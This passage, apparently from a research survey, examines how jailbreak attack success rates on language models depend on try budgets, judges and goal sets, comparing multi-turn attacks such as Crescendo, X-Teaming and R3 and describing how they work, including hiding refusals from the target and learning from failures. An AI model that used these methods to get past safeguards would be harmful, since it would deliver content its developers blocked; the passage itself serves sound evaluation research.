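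Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves mattered. They drew 49 replies from Llama 2 models for each of 100 requests, under each of 49 settings. The share of single replies that succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one that adds up over many tries.

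Plain repetition is a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

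*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without raising the temperature. The team sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. None succeeded on the first try. After 100 tries each, half the requests had produced at least one reply that a language-model judge counted as a success. One of the team checked informally and put the figure at about 42%.

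### Rankings that depend on the budget

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. Against the open model Vicuna, they compared DeepInception, which uses a fixed fictional scenario, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal. Rewriting succeeded on 64%, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When both attacks were allowed at most five replies per goal, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also had only one starting point in the second comparison, instead of five, so the number of replies may account for only part of the reversal.

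Instead of choosing one budget, a tester can report success at every budget up to some limit. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 attacks, most of which look for a single successful prompt. It counts every reply from the target as one call and reports the share of goals on which each attack succeeded within $B$ calls. Within five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, and best-of-N, which resends the request with random changes to its characters, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

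Attacks that make the same number of target calls can use different amounts of computation. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, needed an average of 3.9 calls to the target, but it often called its attacker model many times before sending anything. He and colleagues chose target calls as the main budget because every black-box attack uses them, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send too many suspicious messages. A developer testing its own model has no such limits and may care more about total computation.

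An attack's success rate also varies with the attack's own settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines variants of the same attack while holding the external setup fixed, and recommends reporting the distribution of their success rates. If a team tries 20 variants and publishes only the best result, that figure partly reflects the search for a good variant, which gives it an advantage over a rival attack run once at its default settings.

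### Goals that are not harmful

Conceptual coherence also depends on what the goals represent. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many did not, including one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, over 80% of the time, despite OpenAI's ban.

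Unmodified requests from this set succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. A helpful answer to a harmless question counted as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues' own 83% result for plain repetition came from the same 160 requests, so this problem weakens it too. Nguyen and colleagues used more clearly harmful requests from AdvBench, so their lower figure of 50% is better evidence that repetition can get past a refusal.

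HarmBench goals violate policy more clearly, but the choice of goals can still change an attack's success rate. In the Mastermind comparison, Crescendo succeeded far more often on StrongREJECT goals than on HarmBench goals, while Mastermind's success rate hardly changed. A ranking of attacks on one set of goals therefore may not hold on another.

### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss a real success, or it can pass a failure. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$ and the judge sees one reply per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

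$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When most attempts fail, a judge with a modest false-positive rate can report more false successes than real ones. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 goals, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 20% of failures as successes. The judge will report nine of the ten real successes and 18 of the 90 failures, so the measured success rate will be 27% instead of 10%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be false.

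If a tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.27 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

A judge's error rates can differ between targets, so using the same judge for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, where attacks succeed on exactly half of the goals for each. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its errors alone make the expected reported success rate 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. It recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first model and 90% on the second, and it wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failed attacks as successes.

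Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a successful jailbreak, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. An attack that confuses the target model may make it produce nonsense containing alarming words, which a judge can mistake for harmful information.

### How unreliable judges are

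Human labels give the most direct evidence of how accurate judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks, including PAIR and best-of-N, against four open models on 100 HarmBench goals. The researchers and hired labellers then rated more than 6,000 replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or more as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each attack and model pair, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

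The test behind that result consisted mostly of difficult cases, so it does not show that the judges would be wrong about half of all replies. The team labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The difficult cases still matter because a success rate depends on replies that at least one judge considers successful. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many of the labelled replies were harmful, so the overall rate of false alarms is unclear.

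Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed replies, and its errors are independent. If an attack produces ten failed replies for a goal, the probability of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

With 50 failed replies, it is 64%. So a judge that looks reliable on single replies can greatly inflate the success rate of an attack that makes many tries. The errors are usually less independent than this calculation assumes, since a judge that correctly rejects one reply tends to reject similar ones. In the human-labelled data, false positives especially benefited best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 tries per goal.

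The same team recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In the earlier example, precision is 9 out of 27, so the corrected rate is 9%. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real success that the judge missed.

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much a full ranking of attacks can depend on the choice of judge. They ran eight attacks against three small open models on 50 goals and judged success in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored each reply's risk. A language model, Qwen3-30B, applied StrongREJECT's criteria.

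| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under the first two methods and last under the third. When the team read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step had picked, 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful help. The results for DeepInception show that the judges differed in more than strictness, since the classifier counted no successes for it and the language model counted 56 out of 150.

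These figures show that the judges disagree, but not which judge was right about each reply. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the full set, did not repeat the complete experiment, and used Qwen3-30B both as a judge and inside two of the attacks. The gap between 96% and 2.7% is still far too large to treat the methods as interchangeable.

### Five multi-turn attacks under the same rules

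Most of these experiments concern single prompts. A multi-turn attack gives testers more to control, because it can spend a message on continuing, rewriting or starting again. MT-JailBench, built by Zhang and colleagues, separates each attack into five modules that testers can swap: the strategy, the generator that writes messages, the method for rewriting a failed message, the flow control that decides what to do next, and the judge. The team used it to compare five attacks on 159 HarmBench goals:

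| Attack | Strategy | When it plans its messages | What guides the next step | Original type of judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | Refusals | Five-point scale |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Beforehand | Similarity to the goal | Yes or no |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | Beforehand | Refusals | Yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | Varies by attempt | Beforehand | Refusals | Five-point scale |
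| X-Teaming | Varies by attempt | During the conversation | Judge's score | Five-point scale |

The team chose the five-point judge for its own version of Crescendo. Every test used Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker, so differences in the attacker's general ability could not affect the ranking.

The first experiment compared two budgets, both with at most five turns per conversation. The larger allowed 50 messages and kept each attack close to its original design, with up to ten strategies for X-Teaming and five starting points for ActorBreaker. The smaller allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. A second experiment kept the larger budget but required three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

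| Attack | 50 messages, own judge | Ten messages, own judge | 50 messages, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% |

A different attack leads in each column. The smaller budget hurt X-Teaming, ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack most, because these attacks depend on changing course after a failure. X-Teaming also lost 16 to 31 points on each of the other three targets.

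Crescendo's success rate hardly changed with the larger budget, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparatively stable. But their larger budget allowed more retries within a conversation but no additional conversations, whereas much of Crescendo's success in the original experiments came from using ten separate runs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much Crescendo would benefit from a larger budget if it could start new conversations.

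### What three judges agreed on

The three judges were a yes-or-no judge from Chain of Attack, another from Foot-in-the-Door, and the five-point judge used by the other attacks. Requiring all three to agree lowered Foot-in-the-Door's success rate the most, from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. On the same model, Chain of Attack fell from 92.5% to 49.1%, X-Teaming from 87.9% to 72.6%, and Crescendo from 74.2% to 64.8%.

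The five-point judge was consistently the strictest of the three. The two yes-or-no judges usually gave similar results, but on Foot-in-the-Door's replies, the judge from Chain of Attack counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge developed alongside an attack may become too well suited to it and inflate its success rate.

The drop may overstate how weak Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack are. Each attack stops when its own judge reports a success. If that judge is lenient, the attack may stop at a partly compliant reply when another message could have obtained a fuller one. The stricter judges then reject the partial reply after the attack has already ended. A fairer test would rerun each attack using a strict judge to decide when to stop.

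Agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct than agreement between three independent people would be. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they could all misclassify the same types of harmful or harmless reply. When Rahman and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on X-Teaming's attacks with those of LlamaGuard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, the two agreed only 69% of the time.

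### The combined ranking

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the two controls, allowing ten messages and requiring all three judges to agree:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |
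| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |

Crescendo, the oldest of the five and one of the simplest, led on three of the four targets. X-Teaming led on GPT-5 and came second on the others. Chain of Attack would have come first on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3-70B under Zhang and colleagues' original budgets and judges.

The order of the top two attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, is uncertain. Crescendo leads by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points, or seven to 12 goals out of 159. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would typically produce differences of about five points. In the first experiment, Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose by five points when its budget shrank, which suggests that repeated runs can vary by this much. The evidence that these two attacks outperform the other three is stronger, because the gap is much larger on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

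The ranking also applies only to a small number of messages. With ten messages, X-Teaming can try only one strategy and has little room to plan across conversations, which it was designed to do. With 50 messages and all three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four targets. A tester limited to a few messages may prefer Crescendo, while one who wants to search thoroughly has reason to use X-Teaming or to run Crescendo many times.

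### Why the message generator matters most

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the attacks mattered by starting with Crescendo and replacing one module at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Every version targeted GPT-4o with at most 20 messages. Replacing the generator lowered success substantially. Changing the rewriting method or flow control made a smaller difference, although good choices still helped.

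The Crescendo and X-Teaming generators write each message after reading the conversation so far, while those of the other three attacks prepare their messages beforehand. This plausibly explains Crescendo's advantage, because a message can build on something specific in the target's last reply. But the experiment did not isolate this factor, since the generators also had different instructions and examples. The team also had to simplify some modules to make them interchangeable. For example, X-Teaming's generator could use only its first strategy, and Foot-in-the-Door kept only one of its two ways of recovering from a refusal.

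The team then built a new attack, CrescendoX, from Crescendo's generator and X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control. On 21 target models, it succeeded on an average of 71.0% of goals, compared with 55.5% for Crescendo and 50.7% for X-Teaming. It did best on 19 of the models, including GPT-5, where it reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. Crescendo did better than CrescendoX on the other two, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8% vs. 24.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.4% vs. 18.2%).

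These results support the conclusion about modules because the combination the team chose using GPT-4o also worked on many other models. Only the five-point judge scored the results, and it also steered the attacks, so the absolute rates are less certain than the ranking.

The generator's importance also helps explain the conflicting results for Crescendo. Novikova and colleagues wrote new instructions for Crescendo's attacker, without the example conversations that MT-JailBench's version includes, and gave them to older models. Their limit of 20 messages probably didn't cause their low rates, since Zhang and colleagues measured 79.3% on GPT-4o with only ten. Stricter judging lowered Crescendo's rate by about ten points in MT-JailBench, far too little to bring it down to 4.4%.

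Conditions shared by all the attacks, such as the older attacker models, the judge or the shortened replies, probably also lowered success rates. In the same experiment, the other two existing attacks succeeded on no more than 10.0% of goals per run against GPT-4o, and R3 reached only 24.4%. The results allow comparisons between attacks within Novikova and colleagues' setup, where R3 did better, but they don't show how well Crescendo works elsewhere.

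The unusually large budget in X-Teaming's own paper is a more likely explanation for the difference between its two results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since MT-JailBench found that X-Teaming succeeds much less often when it can't try new plans.

### Resampling one strategy or using many

Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo, which resamples a single fixed strategy, with X-Teaming, which uses a new strategy for every run. They tested both on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with the same rewriting method and flow control. Crescendo succeeded sooner, but the two reached similar success rates over 15 runs.

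This may be because conversations that begin with different personas and topics then converge on the same goal. The team measured how similar in meaning the attacks on the same goal were at each turn, with 1 meaning identical. Against GPT-4o, X-Teaming's opening messages were more varied than Crescendo's, with average similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.81. Averaged over all turns, the scores were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.82.

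This result casts doubt on the value of having many strategies. But MT-JailBench's five attacks did not include Mastermind or AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuse strategies from earlier goals, so the result doesn't show that a library of proven strategies is useless. In their own ablations, Mastermind's success on GPT-5 rose with the size of its repository, and ASTRA did much better with retrieval than without it. These ablations support libraries, but they don't compare a library with an equal number of fresh attempts using one good strategy.

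He and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo on five target models with at most 100 calls per goal, and it succeeded on an average of 61.7% of goals. In the same comparison, PAIR, which has no strategy library, reached 60.8%, TAP reached 70.3%, and best-of-N reached 81.3%. AutoDAN-Turbo did well on two Llama models, at 92.0% and 89.5%, but poorly on OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, at 38.5% and 16.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language. AutoDAN-Turbo chooses its strategies by comparing refusals, so near-identical refusals give it little basis for choosing.

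This is the best available evidence against libraries when methods have equal access to the target, but it has two weaknesses. The attacker was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu and colleagues had found that stronger attackers make better use of the same library. The judge was LlamaGuard 4, whose false positives would tend to favor best-of-N because it makes so many random attempts, so having humans check the replies could reduce its lead.

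Other papers have given AutoDAN-Turbo much less opportunity to learn. *Not All Turns Matter* gave it one warm-up round, two learning iterations and two tries per attempt, which kept its target calls close in number to those of its rivals. Gautam and colleagues gave it a ready-made library but only two rounds per request, where the original allowed 150. Two rounds took about five hours for 100 requests on one target, and 150 would have taken about 75 times as long. Both limits were practical, but low scores under these conditions mainly show that AutoDAN-Turbo is poorly suited to short runs.

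An equal budget per goal is hard to apply to a library, because building one uses many messages before the test begins. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, building a library took 50,000 messages over 400 goals. Using that library to test one model on the same goals adds 125 messages per goal. If the library transfers to 20 models, the addition falls to about six messages per goal for each model. A library may therefore be more worthwhile for a company that tests every new release than for a researcher who needs a single measurement.

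MT-JailBench could separate these effects by putting Mastermind's strategy library into the benchmark's strategy module while keeping Crescendo's generator. One group of runs would use strategies from the library, another would use strategies written without it, and a third would resample Crescendo's fixed strategy. All three would use the same number of messages and a judge whose errors the testers had measured. The testers would separately report the resources used to build the library.

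## Replay and resampling experiments: how much the conversation matters

A multi-turn attack can beat a single prompt for three reasons. The earlier exchanges may make the target more willing to comply, because it responds to the whole conversation. The attacker may learn from the target's replies what to ask next. Or the attack may succeed only because it sends more messages, each with its own chance of working. Suppose the chatbot that guards a detective novel names the murderer on the fifth question. Its own remarks about the suspects may have made it more willing to answer, or the attacker may have learned from its fourth answer which question to try. Or the fifth question may have had a one-in-five chance of working even in a fresh chat.

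The difference matters to developers because a monitor that reads whole conversations can catch a gradual build-up but does little against an attacker who opens a new chat for every attempt. Ordinary success rates combine the three effects. Researchers have tried to separate them by replaying old attacks with parts missing, repeating single prompts, and erasing either the attacker's or the target's memory.

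### AutoAdv and the number of tries

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) found one of the largest reported gaps between single-message and multi-turn success rates. It used Grok-3-mini to disguise harmful requests and send them to a target model. If the target refused, Grok-3-mini used the refusal to write a follow-up in the same conversation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 35% of requests with one message and on 86% with up to five.

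The conversation had up to five chances to succeed, while the single prompt had one. If each single-turn attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed on about 88% of requests, slightly more than the conversation did. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but we can't rule out from the published comparison that the extra attempts explain the whole difference.

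In a second *AutoAdv* paper, from November, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) reported a 95% success rate on the same model within six turns, which they describe as a 24% improvement over single-turn attacks. The first message alone must therefore have succeeded on more than 70% of requests, about twice the earlier rate. The two papers are not directly comparable because this one used a mix of AdvBench and HarmBench goals, but the multi-turn advantage depends on how good the opening message is.

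The November attacker also learns across goals. A "pattern manager" sorts successful prompts into 28 categories of technique and ranks them. Frequency among successes and average score each count for 30% of the rank, past success on the same target for 25%, and success near the same turn for 15%. The top five techniques go into the attacker's instructions. Without this memory, success fell from 95% to 89%, a difference of six goals out of 100. Removing the handwritten example jailbreaks lowered success more, to 78%.

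The success rate rose with each added turn, but by less at later turns. Reddy and colleagues conclude that prolonged engagement weakens the target's safeguards. Repeated independent attempts would produce the same curve, because attacks succeed on the easy goals first and only the hard ones remain.

Their scoring rule may also favour long conversations. With $R = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with convincingness $C$ and specificity $L$ each rated from 1 to 5, the score is

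$$S = \frac{C + L + 5(1 - R)}{15}$$

and anything above 0.5 counts as a jailbreak. A reply that doesn't refuse passes with ratings of 1 and 2, the second-worst combination possible. StrongREJECT's own formula would give that reply 0.125 out of 1. Even a refusal passes if the judge rates it 4 for both qualities. Each extra turn is another opportunity for such a reply to end the attack as a "success".

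One way to test whether the conversation matters is to give single prompts as many tries as the conversation has. Yang, Lee and colleagues made this comparison in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) and found multi-turn attacks roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn ones. Novikova and colleagues, whose attack depends on conversation, accept that any claim about multi-turn structure now requires a comparison at matched budgets.

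The conversation could still matter even if the success rates were equal. The attacker might learn from each refusal, while the same refusal, still in the history, makes the target more likely to refuse again, and the two effects could cancel out. Testing this requires experiments that change the information given to the attacker or the target, but not both.

### The same words in one message or several

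One approach keeps the attacker's words fixed and changes only whether they are sent in one turn or several. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each one either as a single prompt or split over several turns. The attacker never adapted and each format had one try, so the multi-turn format could not gain from adaptation or repeated attempts. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%.

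Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on the finding that different prompts worked in each format. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only when split across turns, and 8.3% only when sent whole. Those percentages are consistent with 12 successful prompts, of which five worked only when split and one only when whole. If the format made no difference, a result at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The team acknowledges that it ran each prompt only once, so it could not tell a prompt that needs several turns from one that succeeded by chance. Splitting a coded message also differs greatly from Crescendo's gradual approach, because the early turns contain only fragments of the code.

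In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), which puts all the human's messages from a conversation into one prompt. They converted 537 successful jailbreak conversations by professional red-teamers, using three layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a piece of code. The table compares the success rate of the original conversations with the average for the three layouts and with the rate when the best of the three replies counts.

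| Target | Original conversation | Average layout | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline claim is that single prompts beat conversations by up to 17.5 points. That figure comes from the last column, where the single prompts get three tries and the conversation gets one, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it is a best case. With one try each, the single prompts average 78.5% across the four models and the conversations average 76.8%. Of the 12 pairings of layout and model, six did better than the conversation and six did worse.

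The conversation added little to the success rate once someone had written the messages, but it may have produced fuller answers. The share of replies with the maximum harmfulness score was lower for the single prompt in ten of the 12 pairings. On GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 31.7% with the conversation to between 15.6% and 22.9% with the single prompt.

M2S removes less context than it seems to. The prompt asks the target to answer the questions in order, so by the time it reaches the last, harmful one, it has already answered the others in the same reply. The red-teamers also found their questions by talking to a model, so the M2S prompts reflect whatever they learned.

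### The effective horizon

Wei and colleagues tested how much conversation history a successful attack needs. They took the attacker's messages from a finished conversation, deleted some from the beginning, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. If the shortened version reached the same score, the deleted messages weren't necessary to reach it.

Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original attack, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages up to that turn. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the score, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

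$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k \in \{1,\dots,j\} : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}, \qquad \text{EHR} = \frac{H_{\text{eff}}}{j}$$

The effective-horizon ratio (EHR) is the effective horizon divided by the number of turns in the full attack. In one five-turn attack, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5, and the last two together scored 5, the same as the full attack. The effective horizon was therefore 2 and the EHR was 0.4.

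Wei and colleagues measured the ratio for attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B and by the trained attacker TROJail on Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 0.51 for 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming. For two-turn attacks, it averaged 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the final message is enough by itself and 1 otherwise, so the final message was enough in about 54% of the two-turn X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones.

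The average five-turn attack needed between two and three of its five messages, so about half of the history was unnecessary. Recent context still seemed to help, because if context had no effect, the last message would always be enough and the ratio would be 0.2. The Crescendo paper had reported a stronger dependence on context in its three-message test on Llama-2.

Luck probably makes the measured horizon too short. A five-turn attack has four shorter versions that could succeed by chance, and the horizon is defined as the length of the shortest version that succeeds. If an attack really needs all five messages, but each shorter replay has a 20% chance of reaching the score by luck, the average measured ratio would be 0.67 instead of 1. Wei and colleagues recommend repeating the replays to get a more robust estimate.

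They also distinguish replaying an attack from discovering it. The deleted turns may have shown the attacker how the target responds, or supplied the idea behind the later messages. The effective horizon holds the attacker's knowledge fixed and measures only what the target's context must contain for the attack to succeed.

Earlier messages can even reduce an attack's chance of success. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five turns, returned to the highest-scoring turn and allowed up to five more. X-Teaming's success rate rose by an average of 10.5 points over six targets with the full history up to that turn, and by 17.4 points with only the messages needed to recover the score. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the final rates were 25.1% with the full history and 33.9% with the shortened one. Finding the shortest usable history takes extra messages, but the attack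 then succeeds sooner. The average total was slightly lower (16.3 messages against 16.6), so extra tries can't explain the shorter history's advantage with X-Teaming. With another attack, ActorBreaker, the shorter history raised the success rate by 19.2 points, against 14.2 with the full history, but needed about 40% more messages.

The team tested whether early turns help an attacker learn by varying how much credit TROJail's training gave them. When messages before the effective horizon got no credit for the final outcome, success fell in four of nine tests. When they got reduced credit, it rose in all nine, by an average of 6.9 points. This suggests that early messages have some value in training, but the results are erratic. On HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the success rate was 95.3% when early messages kept 10% of the credit and 77.5% when they kept 30%. With Qwen2.5-7B,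 the rates were 85.7% at 10% and 95.8% at 30%. Swings like these could come from differences between training runs.

### When the target remembers nothing

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave the attacker up to 15 rounds and let it remember all of them, but started a fresh session with the target for each message. In the terms used here, these are up to 15 single-turn attempts by an attacker that learns. Any improvement after the first round must come from the attacker's learning or from extra tries.

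The 21 test scenarios concern AI agents rather than requests for harmful text. In one, a coding assistant must not repeat a previous user's password. In another, a model that reviews conference papers must not accept a weak one because of forged scores in the text it receives. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. In the first round, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the target. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9% to 16.8% of the time. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly different range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

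Across all 945 contests, three attacks succeeded in the first round and 108 succeeded within 15 rounds. Repeating the first round 15 times at that success rate would produce a success in at most about 4.7% of contests, well below the actual 11.4%. However, three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely.

Jain and colleagues ran a separate control that gives better evidence. On three scenarios, they compared the usual attacker with one that could see neither its earlier messages nor the replies. Each had 15 tries. The usual attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the other succeeded in none. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 experiments, so access to the conversation clearly mattered in these scenarios.

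This doesn't mean resampling is useless in general, because an attacker that can't see its own messages may write nearly the same one 15 times, whereas a good resampling attack varies its prompts. The attacker with memory also received feedback from the benchmark's scorer, which an outsider attacking a real service would not have. Of the 13 successes with memory, 11 came with Opus as the attacker, so the benefit of memory may depend on a model's ability to use what it learns.

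Jain and colleagues then gave the target a memory too. They tried two sets of instructions for the attacker, one written for a target with no memory and one for a target in a continuing conversation. Each figure in the table comes from 54 contests.

| Attacker's instructions | Target starts fresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a fresh target | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for a continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

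In this experiment, success fell by almost half when the target had the earlier attempts in its context (top row). Even with instructions suited to a conversation, the attacker did far worse against this target than against one that did not retain them.

Most of that protection came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes and must leave out an account number. With the fresh-target instructions, success in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 contests to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, it fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. Whether memory helps a target may therefore depend heavily on the task.

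To test whether the attacker had learned something general, Jain and colleagues replayed the attacker's messages from 62 successful attacks, unchanged, three times against each of three models. Against the model that the attack had originally beaten, 67.2% of replays succeeded, so about a third failed even with the same messages and the same target. Against the other two models, 11.8% succeeded, and more than half of those successes were attacks that had first beaten GPT-5.4 and also worked on Gemini. Much of what the attacker learns therefore seems to be specific to one target.

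### What the attacker remembers and the target forgets

In R3 ("reject, remember, retry"), the attack by Novikova and colleagues, a judge scores each of the target's replies from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden material it exposes. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, R3 deletes the exchange from the target's history. Another model then adds what was tried, and why it failed, to a short summary that the attacker reads in place of the transcript. After ten rejections, R3 accepts the next turn whatever its score.

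Crescendo also removes refused messages from the target's view. Novikova and colleagues argue that an attacker should do this and also keep a record of the reason for each failure. They tested the idea by removing parts of R3, with up to 20 messages per run and five runs per goal:

| Version | Attacker remembers failures | Target sees failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3 | Yes, in a summary | No | 51.1% |
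| Transcript with reasons for rejection | Yes | No | 48.3% |
| Transcript only | No | No | 36.1% |
| No rejection | Yes | Yes | 35.6% |

All four versions had the same budget, so the number of tries can't explain the differences. Deleting failures from the conversation without keeping a record for the attacker gave almost the same result as leaving them in. Results improved only when the attacker had a record of its failures and the target's context did not include them. This fits the possibility that past refusals can help the attacker learn but hurt its chances when they stay in the target's context, and that an ordinary conversation, where both have every refusal, loses much of the benefit of learning.

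The test was small. Each percentage is the unweighted average of two results, one from 15 tasks against Llama-3-8B and one from 90 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o. Changing the result of one Llama task moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the difference between the top two rows. The 15-point drop to the lower rows is harder to dismiss, but different results on about five of the 15 tasks could account for all of it.

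R3's logs also show that much of the attack is repetition. R3 rejected about half of its messages, and only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. A score above 20 indicated that the target had begun to engage, but higher scores did little more to predict whether the attack would succeed. Conversations that had reached 80 or above without yet succeeding later succeeded only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that had peaked between 40 and 60. Once the best score reached 80, almost no new message could beat it, so R3 used its remaining retries on messages it rejected. Novikova and colleagues call R3's process "limited rejection sampling with memory".

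The R3 paper argues that resampling alone can't explain R3's results, because one run of R3 often had a higher success rate than five runs of a rival method. On GPT-4o, the best rival succeeded on 15.6% of HarmBench goals over five runs, less than R3 did in one. But the rivals were all multi-turn attacks, and all had unusually low scores in this setup. The resampling argument depends on a comparison with repeated single prompts, which the paper leaves to future work.

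An attacker can also keep a record of its failures without holding a conversation with the target, as PAIR does. To measure what the conversation itself adds, a tester would have to give R3's summary to an attacker that starts a new chat for every message, with the same limit of 20. Jain and colleagues' experiment comparing targets with and without memory of earlier attempts comes closest. Attacks did much better in fresh sessions, but the experiment used three agent tasks, not the requests for harmful content that most jailbreak studies use.

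## Theory and interpretability: why aligned models give way

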